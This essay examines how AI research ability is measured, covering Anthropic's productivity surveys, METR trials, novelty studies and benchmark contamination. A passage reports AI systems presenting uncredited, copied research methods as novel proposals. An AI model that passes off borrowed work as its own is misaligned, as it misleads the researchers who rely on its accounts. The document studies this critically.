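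*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticises the survey more sharply, objecting that the system card doesn't make clear what "productivity uplift" means. On a straightforward reading, a 4x uplift would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to lose AI altogether if each employee could work four hours for every hour that passes. Redwood thinks that is very unlikely. Its rough guess is that AI was worth about as much as making the staff work 1.55 times faster.

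People can also give a high answer honestly. Take a researcher whose known-method work goes 10 times faster and whose other work goes 1.2 times faster. If known-method work used to take 30% of her time, the formula gives her a speedup of 1.6. But now that this work is so cheap, she does much more of it, until it fills half her day again. If you ask how long today's work would have taken without AI, the answer is:

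$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 1.2 = 5.6$$

So she could truthfully say 5.6x, even though she wouldn't have chosen to do all that work without AI. Anthropic tries to prevent this mistake by asking about projects that staff would have worked on anyway, but it's hard to know whether 130 busy people read the question carefully enough to avoid it.

#### What the company estimated for overall progress

Making researchers faster doesn't speed up AI progress by the same amount. The Mythos Preview card explains that promising ideas have to be tested at large scale, and the company has limited computing power for this. Anthropic combined the survey result with an estimate of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output (its elasticity) and found that progress sped up by less than 2x. It adds that doubling the pace of progress would require an uplift roughly ten times larger, or about 40x.

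The card doesn't give the elasticity, but we can work out a rough value. Suppose progress grows as some fixed power *e* of researchers' output. If 40 times the output doubles progress, then:

$$40^e = 2, \quad \text{so} \quad e \approx 0.19$$

With that value, 4 times the output would make progress about 1.3 times faster. Redwood disagrees with this step too. It thinks the speed of progress would double at about 5 times the output, which implies an *e* of about 0.43, and that really having 4 times the output would make progress about 1.75 times faster.

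The disagreements about uplift and elasticity partly cancel out. Anthropic's survey figure of 4x and its low elasticity give about 1.3, while Redwood's guess of 1.55x and its higher elasticity give about 1.2. Both results are rough, since neither organisation necessarily uses a fixed power, but they suggest that the two disagree less about the present than it seems. They disagree much more about the future. If the uplift at Anthropic reached 10x, the lower elasticity would give about 1.5 and the higher one about 2.7.

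Anthropic's estimate also draws on staff claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. The company followed up on each claim and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people first thought, or different. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. That would count against a claim of discovery, but it is the kind of help that the speedup claim is about.

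These steps don't subtract anything for recall, and they don't need to, because the 4x figure and the figure below 2x both refer to real projects, where the model uses whatever it knows.

Since then, the estimate for overall progress has not exceeded 2x. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report says AI has made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

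### Measuring real work

Instead of correcting a test score, evaluators can time people doing their jobs. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this in a randomised trial in the first half of 2025. The trial involved 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from projects they already worked on, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

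Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to make them faster. This mismatch is one reason people distrust surveys like Anthropic's, although the models in this trial were much weaker than Mythos Preview.

Contamination was not a concern in this trial, even though the models had quite possibly seen much of the developers' public code in training. They would have the same advantage the next time a developer used them on those projects, so they would help as much then as they did in the trial. The result is harder to apply to a company whose code is private, because the models would have less to recall.

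METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools from August 2025. It recruited 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial, and collected more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

METR thinks these estimates are probably too low. Some developers refused to join the study because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, between 30% and 50% said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. A cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made these problems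 worse. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long any one task had taken.

The time-share formula shows how much missing tasks could affect the result. Suppose the tasks that developers held back make up 30% of their working time and go 10 times faster with AI, like the one that takes two hours instead of 20. Suppose the other 70% takes 4% less time, as it did for the new recruits. The trial would find a speedup of 1.04, but the true speedup would be about 1.4. The 30% is a guess, and METR says only that its data are very weak evidence about the size of the effect.

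Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI to answer one. In METR's later survey (2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, and METR suspects this is because they remember how far people's impressions have differed from measured results. METR also looked at some respondents' public work and found signs that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

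According to Anthropic's records, its typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day to the company's codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote most of it. Like METR's trial, this count covers real work, so it needs no correction for recall.

Anthropic says that the 8x increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Staff also use Claude for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, such as clearing up old problems in the code. More jobs of that kind could increase the amount of code without speeding up the most important research.

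Anthropic also tracks how often Claude's coding sessions succeed without a person correcting Claude. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. But a Claude model judges which sessions succeeded, and it may count too many of them as successes. Anthropic could test this by having people outside the company rate a random sample of the same sessions without seeing the model's ratings.

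## When the claim is new discovery

For a speedup claim, it doesn't matter where a model's suggestions come from. But a tester who claims a discovery has to show that the answer is new, and people mean different things by "new."

### New to whom?

The philosopher Margaret Boden called an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. A pupil who proves for herself that there is no largest prime number is psychologically creative, even though Euclid proved it more than two thousand years ago.

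A result produced by an AI model can be new in three senses. It is new to the model if the model worked it out instead of recalling it or looking it up, which Boden calls psychological creativity. It is new to the literature if nobody has published it. This is slightly weaker than Boden's historical creativity, since a laboratory may have had the result for years without publishing it. It is new to the judges if the experts who grade it don't recognise it, which depends mostly on what they have read.

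| What the model did | New to the model? | New to the literature? | New to the judges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restated an old paper that the judges haven't read | No | No | Yes |
| Worked out a finding published after its knowledge cutoff | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Worked out a finding that a laboratory has but hasn't published | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless they work there |
| Worked out a finding that nobody has | Yes | Yes | Yes |

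A claim of new discovery requires results that are new to the literature, so recalling a published answer defeats it completely. If contamination is knowledge that helps more on the test than on the target work, a remembered answer is always contamination here, because it doesn't help with questions nobody has answered.

Recalling a method, unlike recalling the answer, does not invalidate a model's discovery, because human discoverers also use techniques they learned from other people. So a fair test of discovery hides the answer but leaves the model everything else it knows.

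Few tests directly check whether a result is new to the literature. Testers usually infer that a model can discover things when a panel of experts finds its idea unfamiliar, or when it reaches a known finding that it supposedly hadn't seen, but either inference can be wrong.

### Ideas that looked new to experts

In a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, experts rated research proposals written by an AI system as more novel than proposals written by people. The experts were asked to judge novelty and feasibility, but not to look for copying. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) used the same system to write new proposals and told 13 experts to presume plagiarism and look for the source.

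The experts graded 50 documents. Thirty-six were fresh proposals on 12 language-processing topics that the experts had named as their specialities. The other 14 were showcase examples: four proposals that Si and colleagues had released and ten papers by The AI Scientist, an early system that runs its own experiments and writes them up. Only papers available by April 2024 counted as sources, to match the cutoff of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which generated the fresh proposals. Whenever an expert gave a 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the suspected source's authors and adjusted the score if those authors disagreed.

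| Score | Meaning | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers step by step | 9 |
| 4 | Much of the method combines two or three earlier papers | 9 |
| 3 | Decent similarity to earlier methods, but no exact source | 16 |
| 2 | Very slight similarity | 14 |
| 1 | Completely new | 2 |

Source authors confirmed that 12 of the 18 documents scoring 4 or 5 were copied or heavily borrowed. Those 12 are 24% of all 50 documents, which is the paper's headline figure. Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the source authors for the other six, and including those raises the figure to 36%. The confirmed share was higher among the showcase examples (5 of 14) than among the fresh proposals (7 of 36).

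One of the showcase proposals, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", describes a way to measure how unsure a language model is of its answers. Its method corresponds step by step to the one in a 2023 paper, except that the proposal has a "resonance graph" where the paper has a "weighted adjacency matrix". The reviewers in the 2024 study hadn't noticed this, so they reasonably reported the proposal as new.

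The 24% rate is imprecise. With 50 documents, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 37%. The rate could be too high, because experts who look for plagiarism tend to find it, and in four cases the source authors lowered the score by two points or more. But source authors may also be quick to recognise their own work in someone else's. The rate could also be too low, because the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources.

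The biggest gap is that nobody graded human-written proposals in the same way, so we can't say that the AI system copied more than a doctoral student would. Even so, a favourable novelty rating from experts is weak evidence that an idea is new to the literature.

The study also can't show whether the model recalled a copied method from training or read it in a search result, because the software retrieved related papers before the model wrote anything. The difference matters for contamination in the narrow sense, but the discovery claim fails either way.

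Automatic novelty checks don't fix the problem. In the software's own check, a model searches an academic database and compares the proposal with what it finds. This check rejects only about 1% of proposals, so most of the 24% had already passed it. Gupta and Pruthi also had GPT-4o disguise 480 real papers as new proposals. The same kind of check caught 51.3% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 68.5% with GPT-4o. Both models caught about 89% when they were also given the source paper, so the hard part is finding the right paper to compare. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 it was given. Ding and colleagues found no reported novelty check for most of the research agents they surveyed, and where there is one, passing it is weak evidence that an idea is new.

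Later papers have mostly treated the finding as a warning. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) cites it as a reason to check AI-written claims carefully. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) goes further and argues that uncredited copying is intrinsic to how language models generate text. It cites evidence that models can reproduce passages from their training data word for word, and predicts that the same will happen with ideas. That is plausible, but word-for-word copying is only indirect evidence that models reproduce ideas in new words.

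A related study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), tested whether ideas that impress experts also work. People carried out both AI-written and expert-written ideas, and the AI-written ones turned out much worse than they had looked on paper.

Acceptance by a conference has similar weaknesses. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent the same papers to two committees. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only those accepted. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions give an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

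### Known answers and the FIRE-Bench comparison

Rediscovery tasks use an answer key instead of the experts' impressions. Because the answers are already known, the model may have read them. Better-established findings make grading more reliable, but the model is also more likely to have seen them.

Wang and colleagues tried to estimate how much this matters for FIRE-Bench, their set of rediscovery tasks. In a comparison of scores on older and newer papers, the older ones might simply be easier, so Wang and colleagues also rated each task's difficulty. Without using the agents' scores, they rated each task from 1 to 3 on how many stages the experiment needs, how carefully it must rule out other explanations, and how complex the analysis is. A total of 3 or 4 counted as easy, 5 or 6 as medium, and 7 to 9 as hard. The table shows the average score out of 100, with the number of papers in brackets.

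| Model and difficulty | Papers from before the cutoff | Papers from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) |
| o4-mini, medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) |
| o4-mini, hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) |
| GPT-5, easy | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| GPT-5, medium | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| GPT-5, hard | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

The scores from before the cutoff are higher in three rows and lower in the other three. If the models were recalling the papers, those scores should be higher in all six.

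Comparing scores without accounting for difficulty can exaggerate the evidence of recall. In the same data, GPT-5 averaged 44 on papers from before its cutoff and 30 on later ones, but 6 of the 18 earlier papers were easy, compared with 1 of the 12 later ones. If we give both periods the same mix of difficulty, GPT-5's gap falls from about 15 points to about 7, and o4-mini's disappears. With so few papers, a 7-point gap could easily be chance, though it could also be a modest amount of recall.

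Wang and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive. Cutoff dates are approximate, nobody outside the developers knows what is in the training data, and the groups are small. Publication dates are also a poor guide to whether a model saw a paper in training, since researchers often post papers online months before a conference publishes them.

Even an agent that has read the paper must still write working code, run it and draw a conclusion from the output. This requirement gives the score only limited protection from contamination, because the grader looks only at the written conclusion. An agent that remembers the general finding could run a mediocre experiment and still write the correct conclusion. One of the highest scores, 91.7, came on *Lost in the Middle*, a paper that many later papers discuss. Wang and colleagues attribute high scores on such tasks to the tasks'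 simple experimental design. They may be right, but recall would also produce high scores.

Other tasks suggest that the agents remembered little. One source paper studied racial bias in medical answers by removing every mention of race from patients' notes, then adding back a single label and comparing the results. All four agents skipped the first step and added labels to notes that still contained clues about race, and two of them scored zero. An agent that remembered the paper's method would presumably have used it.

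There is a further problem with using rediscovery to measure discovery. An agent that finds something true and new loses points, because its claim isn't in the answer key. Wang and colleagues looked for such cases among the claims marked wrong. Only 4.5% to 10.9% were even plausible alternatives, so this penalty probably changed the scores very little. It could matter more with better agents. (These runs date mostly from August 2025, and the best agent averaged 46.7.)

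#### Using next year's papers as the answer key

Evaluators can avoid the dilemma by grading against papers that didn't exist when the model was trained. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature of four research areas as it stood at the end of 2025, then compared these with the papers people published between January and August 2026. The agents' proposals matched the ideas in the 2026 papers only 18% as well as those papers matched each other.

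Two of the six models finished training before 2026, so they can't have been trained on any of the papers. They matched more human ideas than the newer models, which might have been trained on some of the papers. Recall would produce the opposite pattern, although the models differ in many other ways.

Matching a model's proposals to next year's papers measures whether its choices resemble those of a research community, which is not the same as discovery. An idea that nobody else had would score nothing. To check whether the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, Zhong and colleagues had experts rate proposals without knowing who wrote them. In this sample, the unmatched proposals received the worst ratings, so they were mostly weaker ideas.

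### Questions whose answers nobody had published

A tester can also use finished research that hasn't been published yet. The answer is known, so the tester can grade the model's attempt, but the model can't have read the answer in a paper. Little research of this kind is available, and each question stops being useful once the paper comes out.

Outside testers gave Claude Mythos Preview a task of this kind. It found four of the five key insights, and Claude Opus 4.6 found two. The researchers who built the task considered the details Mythos Preview rediscovered to be genuine insights that require an understanding of algorithms. This is fairly good evidence that the model can reach results that are new to it. The results were not historically new, since the researchers already had them.

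The comparison between the two models is weaker than it looks, because if they were equally good and each insight were a separate coin toss, Mythos Preview would still lead by two or more insights about one time in six. Anthropic also reports that the model judged the quality of its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. These failings seem important for discovery, and together with a shortage of time they kept the model from finding the last insight and finishing the task. Anthropic regards the result as a lower bound because the testers could run only a limited number of experiments. But unlike most research, the task needed little knowledge of earlier work or of other people's code.

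Anthropic doesn't say what the five insights were. Every part of a solution may already be published even if the task itself isn't, so outsiders can't tell how much the solution required beyond what was in the model's training data.

#### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues published far more detail about a similar test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was built to handle. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days with $3,000 of model use, additional computing power and full access to the web. The original authors then graded the agent's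 paper on their question as they would a conference submission.

This design suits the discovery claim well. It withholds the answer but lets the agent use all the published literature, as a human researcher could. If the agent had succeeded, it could not have done so by recalling a published answer.

The authors gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. But the agents had done all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, and their literature reviews impressed the authors. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the authors' own initial ones.

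The agents went wrong later, when they tested good hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped them after one poor result and settled for something weaker. The agent working on the persona question had planned 42 hours of open exploration but committed to a method after five. When the AI reviewers it consulted found fundamental faults, it added caveats instead of redesigning the work. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

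The persona paper scored higher for originality (3 out of 4) than for quality (2) or clarity (1). The authors were interested in one of its findings, that training a model on a narrow set of responses in a "misaligned" style didn't make the model's behaviour worse more broadly. So the agent did produce something that experts on that exact question hadn't seen. It fell short because the work around that finding was poor, which a test that graded only novelty would have missed.

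Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, and had co-authored the evaluation. Those are real sources of bias, but Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews, and the complaints in them are specific. For example, one agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal could. A repeat of one question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software failed in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan further runs with newer models, and this result is weak evidence of how those will do.

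Mythos Preview did better on its unpublished task, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the NeurIPS results. The unpublished task had a clear goal and gave the model quick feedback on whether an idea had worked, while the NeurIPS questions required the agent to decide what would count as an answer.

### Claims that shrank

Evidence of discovery also comes from people who report that a model did something remarkable in everyday use. For example, Anthropic staff claimed that Mythos Preview had made independent contributions, but these turned out to be smaller than reported when the company followed up. In some cases the model had carried out a person's approach, and in others it became unclear who had contributed what once the company reconstructed the full timeline.

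In these explanations, the ideas came from the conversation rather than from recall of training data. A discovery claim therefore needs a record of what people told the model as well as what it had read, and a benchmark score usually can't provide that record.

Anthropic admits that it followed up only on claims of success, so its account would miss contributions that nobody noticed. It also doesn't describe the individual cases, so outsiders can't check its account. But Anthropic would have benefited from a major discovery by its own model, so its report that the discoveries were smaller than first claimed carries some weight.

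A similar problem arose in September 2026, after Anthropic said that Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria, with possible uses in gene editing. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that about 950 agents searched more than 200,000 enzymes of one family. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, so the claimed discovery was a repeating pattern of DNA next to the enzyme's gene. In the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had studied the system for four years without publishing, and had shared key findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication and had not trained Claude on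 users' conversations. Nobody has shown that Mestre's material influenced the result. If both accounts are accurate, the finding was new to the model and to the literature but not historically new. If the material did influence the result, as Mestre suspects, the finding may not have been new to the model either.

### "All discovery recombines known ideas"

Some people will object that this standard is impossible to meet. Boden herself counted unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas as a form of creativity, and a lot of respected human research is creative in this way. If combining two published methods is only recall when a model does it, then it is also only recall when scientists do it, as most of them do. Gupta and Pruthi's experts found just 2 of 50 documents completely new, and we don't know that human papers would do much better.

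The objection is correct that a result can be new even when its parts are old. Squaring a number and replacing negative numbers with zero were both familiar operations before So and colleagues published squared ReLU. They searched many variants and found that this combination reduces the compute needed to train language models, which nobody could have learned from the earlier literature. A model that proposes a combination has therefore not discovered much until it also shows that the combination works, and nobody had shown that before.

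A proposal can be free of plagiarism without being novel. If it takes its method from two earlier papers, citing both avoids plagiarism but doesn't make the method any newer.

So novelty comes in degrees, and a test can grade it that way. Zhong and colleagues compare documents on five points: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. They used the method to compare proposals with later papers, but a tester could use it with earlier ones. Each point receives a weight that depends on how rarely papers agree on it:

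$$w = -\log_2 p$$

Here *p* is the share of human papers that agree on that point with at least one of the five papers most similar to them. The point has a weight of 1 if half of the human papers do, and 4 if one in sixteen does. Sharing a rare research plan with an earlier paper therefore counts for much more than sharing a common type of contribution.

Suppose, for illustration, that the weights are 1 for the type of contribution, 2 each for the problem and the motivation, 3 for the approach and 4 for the plan, which makes 12 in total. A proposal with a new approach and plan that shares its type, problem and motivation with an earlier paper has an overlap of 5 out of 12, or 42%. A proposal that applies a known approach to a new problem, and shares only the type and approach with an earlier paper, has an overlap of 4 out of 12, or 33%. On this scale, applying an old method to a new problem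 is more original than inventing a new method for an old problem. Some researchers would agree and others would say the opposite, and data on how often papers overlap can't settle the disagreement.

The cutoff is just as arbitrary. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism. If a tester who cared about novelty rather than credit also counted the 3s, the share of documents that failed would rise from 36% to 68%.

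A scale of overlap also leaves out how surprising a result is. A combination that every expert would have expected to work is a smaller discovery than one most would have dismissed. Testers could measure surprise by asking experts to predict an experiment's outcome before seeing it, though the measurement would depend on which experts they asked.

These choices matter much more for a claim that a model can make discoveries than for a comparison between models. If the same experts use the same scale for two models and search equally hard for sources, a large difference in scores probably reflects a real difference between the models, wherever the experts draw the line between new and known. To support a claim of discovery, a tester should report which literature the experts searched and up to what date, how long they searched, what the model had been told, and how much overlap with earlier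 work they allowed. Another tester who would draw the line elsewhere could then still use the result.

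## How benchmark papers state their claim and handle recall

Papers that introduce AI research benchmarks usually say what the benchmark measures, and many describe a precaution against memorised answers. They don't sort their claims into speedup and discovery. A careful precaution can still be the wrong one for the claim, so it helps to read the two together.

### The speedrunning benchmark

Zhao and colleagues built their benchmark from the public GPT-2 contest. Each task starts from one record-holder's training script, and the next record is the target. The contest had produced 21 records by May 2025, giving 20 steps from one record to the next. They dropped one step because its whole gain came from a new version of PyTorch, the software library behind the scripts, leaving 19 tasks.

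The agent can work without help or receive hints about what the next record-holder changed. There are three levels of hint:

- **Level 1:** pseudocode, an outline of the new code that a computer can't run.
- **Level 2:** a description of the change in ordinary English.
- **Level 3:** a short paper about the change.

The score is the fraction of speedup recovered, meaning the share of the human improvement that the agent achieved:

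$$\text{fraction recovered} = \frac{t_{\text{start}} - t_{\text{agent}}}{t_{\text{start}} - t_{\text{next}}}$$

The three times are those of the starting script, the agent's script and the next human record. Suppose the record falls from 300 seconds to 240 and the agent's script takes 270. The agent saved 30 of the 60 seconds that the human record saved, so its score is 0.5. An agent that changes nothing scores 0, and one that beats the next human record scores more than 1. The benchmark's overall score is the average over the 19 tasks.

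The same fraction can correspond to different speedups. In the example, a score of 0.5 means that training takes 10% less time. If the human record had fallen only from 300 seconds to 294, an agent that reached 297 would also score 0.5 but would save only 1%. Anyone forecasting time savings therefore needs the raw times as well.

#### Results for early 2025 models

Zhao and colleagues tested four models (DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) with five ways of organising the agent's search. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. With all three hints, o3-mini recovered 46%, the best result, and DeepSeek-R1 recovered 41%. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it attempted complicated changes and wrote faulty code.

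In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the agents were failing because they lacked a piece of knowledge. The twelfth record depends on FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool released in August 2024, possibly after the knowledge cutoffs of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The researchers gave both models a blog post explaining the tool with examples. The score on that record fell from 0.10 to 0.06 for o3-mini and from 0.09 to 0.07 for DeepSeek-R1.

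This evidence comes from only one record and two old models, but it matters for the speedup claim. If a model can't make good use of documents it reads during the work, what it learned in training is more valuable, and a company can't easily fill gaps in that knowledge by giving it a manual.

The standard tasks are also easier for agents than a long project would be, because each one starts from a script that a human has already improved. Zhao and colleagues tested o3-mini, with all the hints, when it had to build on its own earlier scripts instead. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement, about 20% of the second, and nothing by the third. When it started the second step from the human script, it recovered about 60% of that improvement.

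Prime Intellect's agents later worked on the live contest, and they also depended on new human records to keep improving. A high score on separate tasks may therefore overstate how much progress an agent would make alone.

#### One score under three claims

Zhao and colleagues say that their benchmark mainly tests whether agents can reproduce results rather than innovate. Others could easily use the no-hint score to support broader claims, and what the score means depends on the claim.

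A claim about reproduction concerns whether an agent can turn a description into working code. An agent without hints has no description to follow, so its score is a baseline. Without hints, o3-mini recovered at most 20%, and with all of them it recovered 46%, so the descriptions added at least 26 percentage points.

For a speedup claim, the no-hint score is more useful, because a company's researchers don't have a description of an improvement they haven't found yet. General methods that the model recalls should count, though the scores may overstate the speedup for a company whose scripts already use those methods.

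When the claim is about innovation, a run without hints puts the agent in the position of the human who set the next record only if the agent doesn't know what that person did.

Now suppose a newer model has trained on the contest's published records. Its score without hints rises from 0.20 to 0.80, and its score with hints rises from 0.46 to 0.85. (These increases are invented, and assume that the model is otherwise no better.) Each claim fares differently:

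- **Reproduction.** The hints are now worth 5 points instead of 26. The model may be as good as ever at following descriptions, but it hardly needs them here, so the test no longer shows whether it could implement an unfamiliar one.
- **Speedup.** Suppose that what the model learned from the records would raise its score on comparable private scripts by 0.10. By the working definition, 0.50 of the 0.60 increase is contamination.
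- **Innovation.** The whole increase is contamination, as it is with any remembered answer.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the models they tested may have seen some of the records in training, and that future models almost certainly will have. They don't resolve the problem, but they point out that neither DeepSeek-R1 nor o3-mini accurately reproduced the human speedups. The low scores are also reassuring. An agent can score 0 by leaving the script alone, so memory can hardly have added more than 0.20 to a score of 0.20, though it could add more to a higher score.

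An agent's gain from a hint in the benchmark is a rough estimate of its gain from recalling the same information, because an agent that reads pseudocode for the next record knows roughly what it would know if it remembered that pseudocode from training. The estimate is probably too low if, as the FlexAttention result suggests, models use what they learned in training better than what they read in a prompt.

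Zhao and colleagues also measured how closely each agent's script resembled the human record, to see whether agents had made the intended change or reached the same speed another way. In runs without hints, the same measurement could help detect recall, since a script that closely matches the next record in many arbitrary details probably didn't come from independent experiments. Zhao and colleagues often found that scripts from those runs had barely changed from the starting one, which isn't what a good memory of the next record would produce.

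### MLE-bench and old competitions

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 finished competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, into tasks for agents. In each task, the agent receives a description and a dataset and has 24 hours to train a model and submit predictions. The main score is the percentage of attempts that would have won at least a bronze medal against the original human contestants.

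Chan and colleagues say the benchmark measures real-world progress in machine learning engineering, with tasks that reflect engineers' daily work at leading AI companies. This is closer to a speedup claim than to a discovery claim, although they don't say how much time an agent would save. For either claim, an agent may use well-known methods but shouldn't be able to win by copying an old solution.

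The rules fit that claim well. The agent has to train a separate model to make the predictions, so it can't just write down test answers it remembers. It may not look at solutions online, and GPT-4o checks the logs for violations. The plagiarism detector Dolos compares the agent's code with the top 50 public notebooks for the competition, and Chan and colleagues disqualify any attempt more than 60% similar to any of these notebooks. General methods pass all these checks, but so would a winning solution that the agent remembered and rewrote in sufficiently different code.

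Chan and colleagues ran two tests to check whether the training data had helped GPT-4o. In the first, they compared GPT-4o's familiarity with each competition to its performance there and found no positive relationship. In the second, they rewrote the competition descriptions to make them harder to recognise. GPT-4o won medals at almost the same rate on the two versions (8.5% and 8.4%).

These are sensible tests, but GPT-4o won so few medals that there wasn't much success for recall to explain. Rewriting the description also leaves the dataset unchanged, so a model might still recognise the competition from the data. And the results apply only to GPT-4o. Chan and colleagues tried to include Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the service kept blocking its output as recitation. The model may have been repeating old solutions, or just writing very common code.

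Chan and colleagues admit that agents can often use newer technology than the human contestants had, and none of these checks address that. An agent that has seen nothing about a 2018 competition can still beat its contestants by using a 2023 method. A company that wants an engineer today should count knowledge of that method as part of the agent's ability. But the knowledge is contamination if the claim is that the agent is as skilled as a human medallist, because the medallist didn't have the same literature to draw on.

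#### Later checks on the same competitions

*MLE-STAR* (2025) presents an agent built for this kind of task and checks its solutions against 25 Kaggle discussions from seven competitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each discussion with solutions the agent wrote using Gemini 2.0 Flash, 75 pairs in all, and judged every solution sufficiently novel. Comparing a solution with a possible source is much easier than searching for one. But the check covers only a few discussions, and the agent could have learned a solution from a notebook that wasn't checked.

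A more direct approach is to use competitions whose solutions never became public. *ML2B* (2025), a benchmark with task descriptions in 14 languages, includes 35 competitions, 10 of them closed. University courses or small organisations ran the closed ones, which have no public solution code or forum discussions. An agent can still use everything it knows about machine learning, but it is very unlikely to have read a solution. Closed competitions therefore suit a claim about engineering skill better than a plagiarism detector does. But a course competition may be easier than a public one with large prizes, so we can't treat the difference between an agent's scores on the two kinds as the effect of recall.

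*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) gives some indirect evidence. It compares two ways of using the same model on these competitions. In one, the model wrote a complete script as text and saw error messages if the script failed. In the other, it could look through the data, run code and fix problems as it worked. Strong models did much better in the second arrangement, and adding further machinery to it, such as a search procedure or a team of agents, did not significantly raise their scores.

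The model had the same training in both arrangements, so recall alone can't explain the scores in the better one. Recall could still contribute a lot, because a model that partly remembers a winning solution also benefits from being able to run and repair it.

### AIRA2 and the limits of a medal rate

By 2026, agents were winning far more medals than GPT-4o had. The system in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) runs eight agents at once, each on its own graphics processor. It keeps a population of solutions and repeatedly has the agents alter or combine the better ones. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it won at least a bronze medal on 30 of the MLE-bench competitions in 72.2% of runs after 24 hours and 76.7% after 72 hours.

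Hambardzumyan and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from reasoning and how much from retrieving solutions the model saw in training. More search might simply give the model more chances to recall one. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of recalling a winning approach. Ten attempts would produce one about 18% of the time, and 100 attempts about 87% of the time. Recall could therefore produce a score that keeps rising with more computing, just as we would expect from a good researcher.

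The paper also concludes that agents in earlier work got worse over long runs because of noisy evaluation, not memorisation. This finding concerns whether an agent overfits its solutions to the data it uses to check them, which is a separate question from what the model read before the competition started.

One of the paper's examples shows why reasoning and retrieval are hard to separate. In a competition about magnetic interactions between atoms, AIRA2 began with SchNet, a published neural network for molecules. It then added a second quantity for the network to predict, and the score got worse. The agent noticed in its logs that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed and that the network was still improving. It kept the second quantity, trained a larger network for longer and won a bronze medal. It won gold after combining this approach with data preparation from another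 attempt.

The agent can't have remembered how long its own training run took, so it must have reasoned its way to that diagnosis. SchNet was in the published literature, and the idea of adding a second quantity may also have been in an old solution. The gold medal depended on all three, and there is no obvious way to measure how much each contributed. A speedup claim doesn't require that breakdown, as long as the agent could do something similar on a problem without public solutions.

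#### When everything is fair game

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also offer a practical argument for no longer trying to exclude old solutions. They suggest treating all available material as "fair game" and asking agents to improve on the best existing work. An agent would read the winning solutions and technical blog posts and look for what is missing from them.

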